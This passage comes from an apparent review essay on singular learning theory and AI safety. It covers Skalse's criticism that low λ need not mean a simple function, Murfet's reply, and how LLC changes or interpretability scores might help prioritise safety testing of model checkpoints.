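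Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw their main evidence that the theory applies to ordinary training from an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. The theory predicts this order for a posterior as n grows, but in the experiment the number of training steps grew instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the understanding needed for safety may be intractable. They draw a comparison with steam engines, which became safe at high pressures only after engineers understood thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) makes the same comparison in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

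Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. He says a low λ does not have to mean that the function is simple. His example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five weights. He claims that λ is lower for a complicated polynomial than for a constant.

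The example does not work as stated. If the inputs take at least five different values, λ is 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and the function x⁴, and the constant has the higher multiplicity, which slightly favors it. But Skalse's general point is correct, and a model with one weight is enough to show it:

$$y = x^4 + w^2(1 - x^4) + \text{noise}.$$

At w = 1 the function is the constant 1, the loss rises as the square of a change in w, and λ is ½. At w = 0 the function is x⁴, the loss rises as the fourth power of that change, and λ is ¼. The free energy penalty is therefore lower for x⁴, the more complicated function.

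Daniel Murfet, a co-author of *You Are What You Eat*, largely accepts this point in the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He replies that λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular model, not how complex the function is. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with surplus parameters can generalize at all, but not why neural networks do so on real data. He reduces the second question to why their λ is low on such data, and he considers that question open. Skalse agrees that this reduction is useful and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he would rather study directly which functions a network's parameters tend to produce. Foré replies that such work could count as learning theory for singular models.

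The remaining disagreement is mostly about research priorities. Skalse and Murfet both expect the theory to help explain abrupt changes during training. This is a much more modest claim than saying that a low λ makes a network safe to release.

### Uses that need less accuracy

A criterion can be useful for safety even if it isn't enough to base a decision on. If a sudden change in the LLC leads a developer to test a checkpoint more closely, a false alarm leads only to extra tests. Suppose 5 of 100 checkpoints have a serious fault, and a warning score flags three of those five and 19 of the other 95. Testing the 22 flagged checkpoints would find three faulty ones if the tests are good, while testing 22 at random would find about one on average. But two of the 78 unflagged checkpoints would also be faulty, so the lack of a flag could not justify a release.

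The grokking results give some reason to try the LLC in this role, provided that the sampled networks make the same predictions as the original. The LLC would also have to outperform simpler warning signs, such as a change in the training loss or in a short behavioral test. Free energy might help developers choose which pretraining checkpoints to fine-tune first, and they would then run safety tests on the fine-tuned models.

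Scores for explanations can set priorities in the same way. A short, faithful circuit may deserve an early intervention test even if other circuits explain the behavior equally well. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. That risk is greatest when developers use an explanation to declare a model safe. Even an incomplete explanation is useful if it suggests a possible trigger, because developers can test whether inputs containing the trigger cause the fault.
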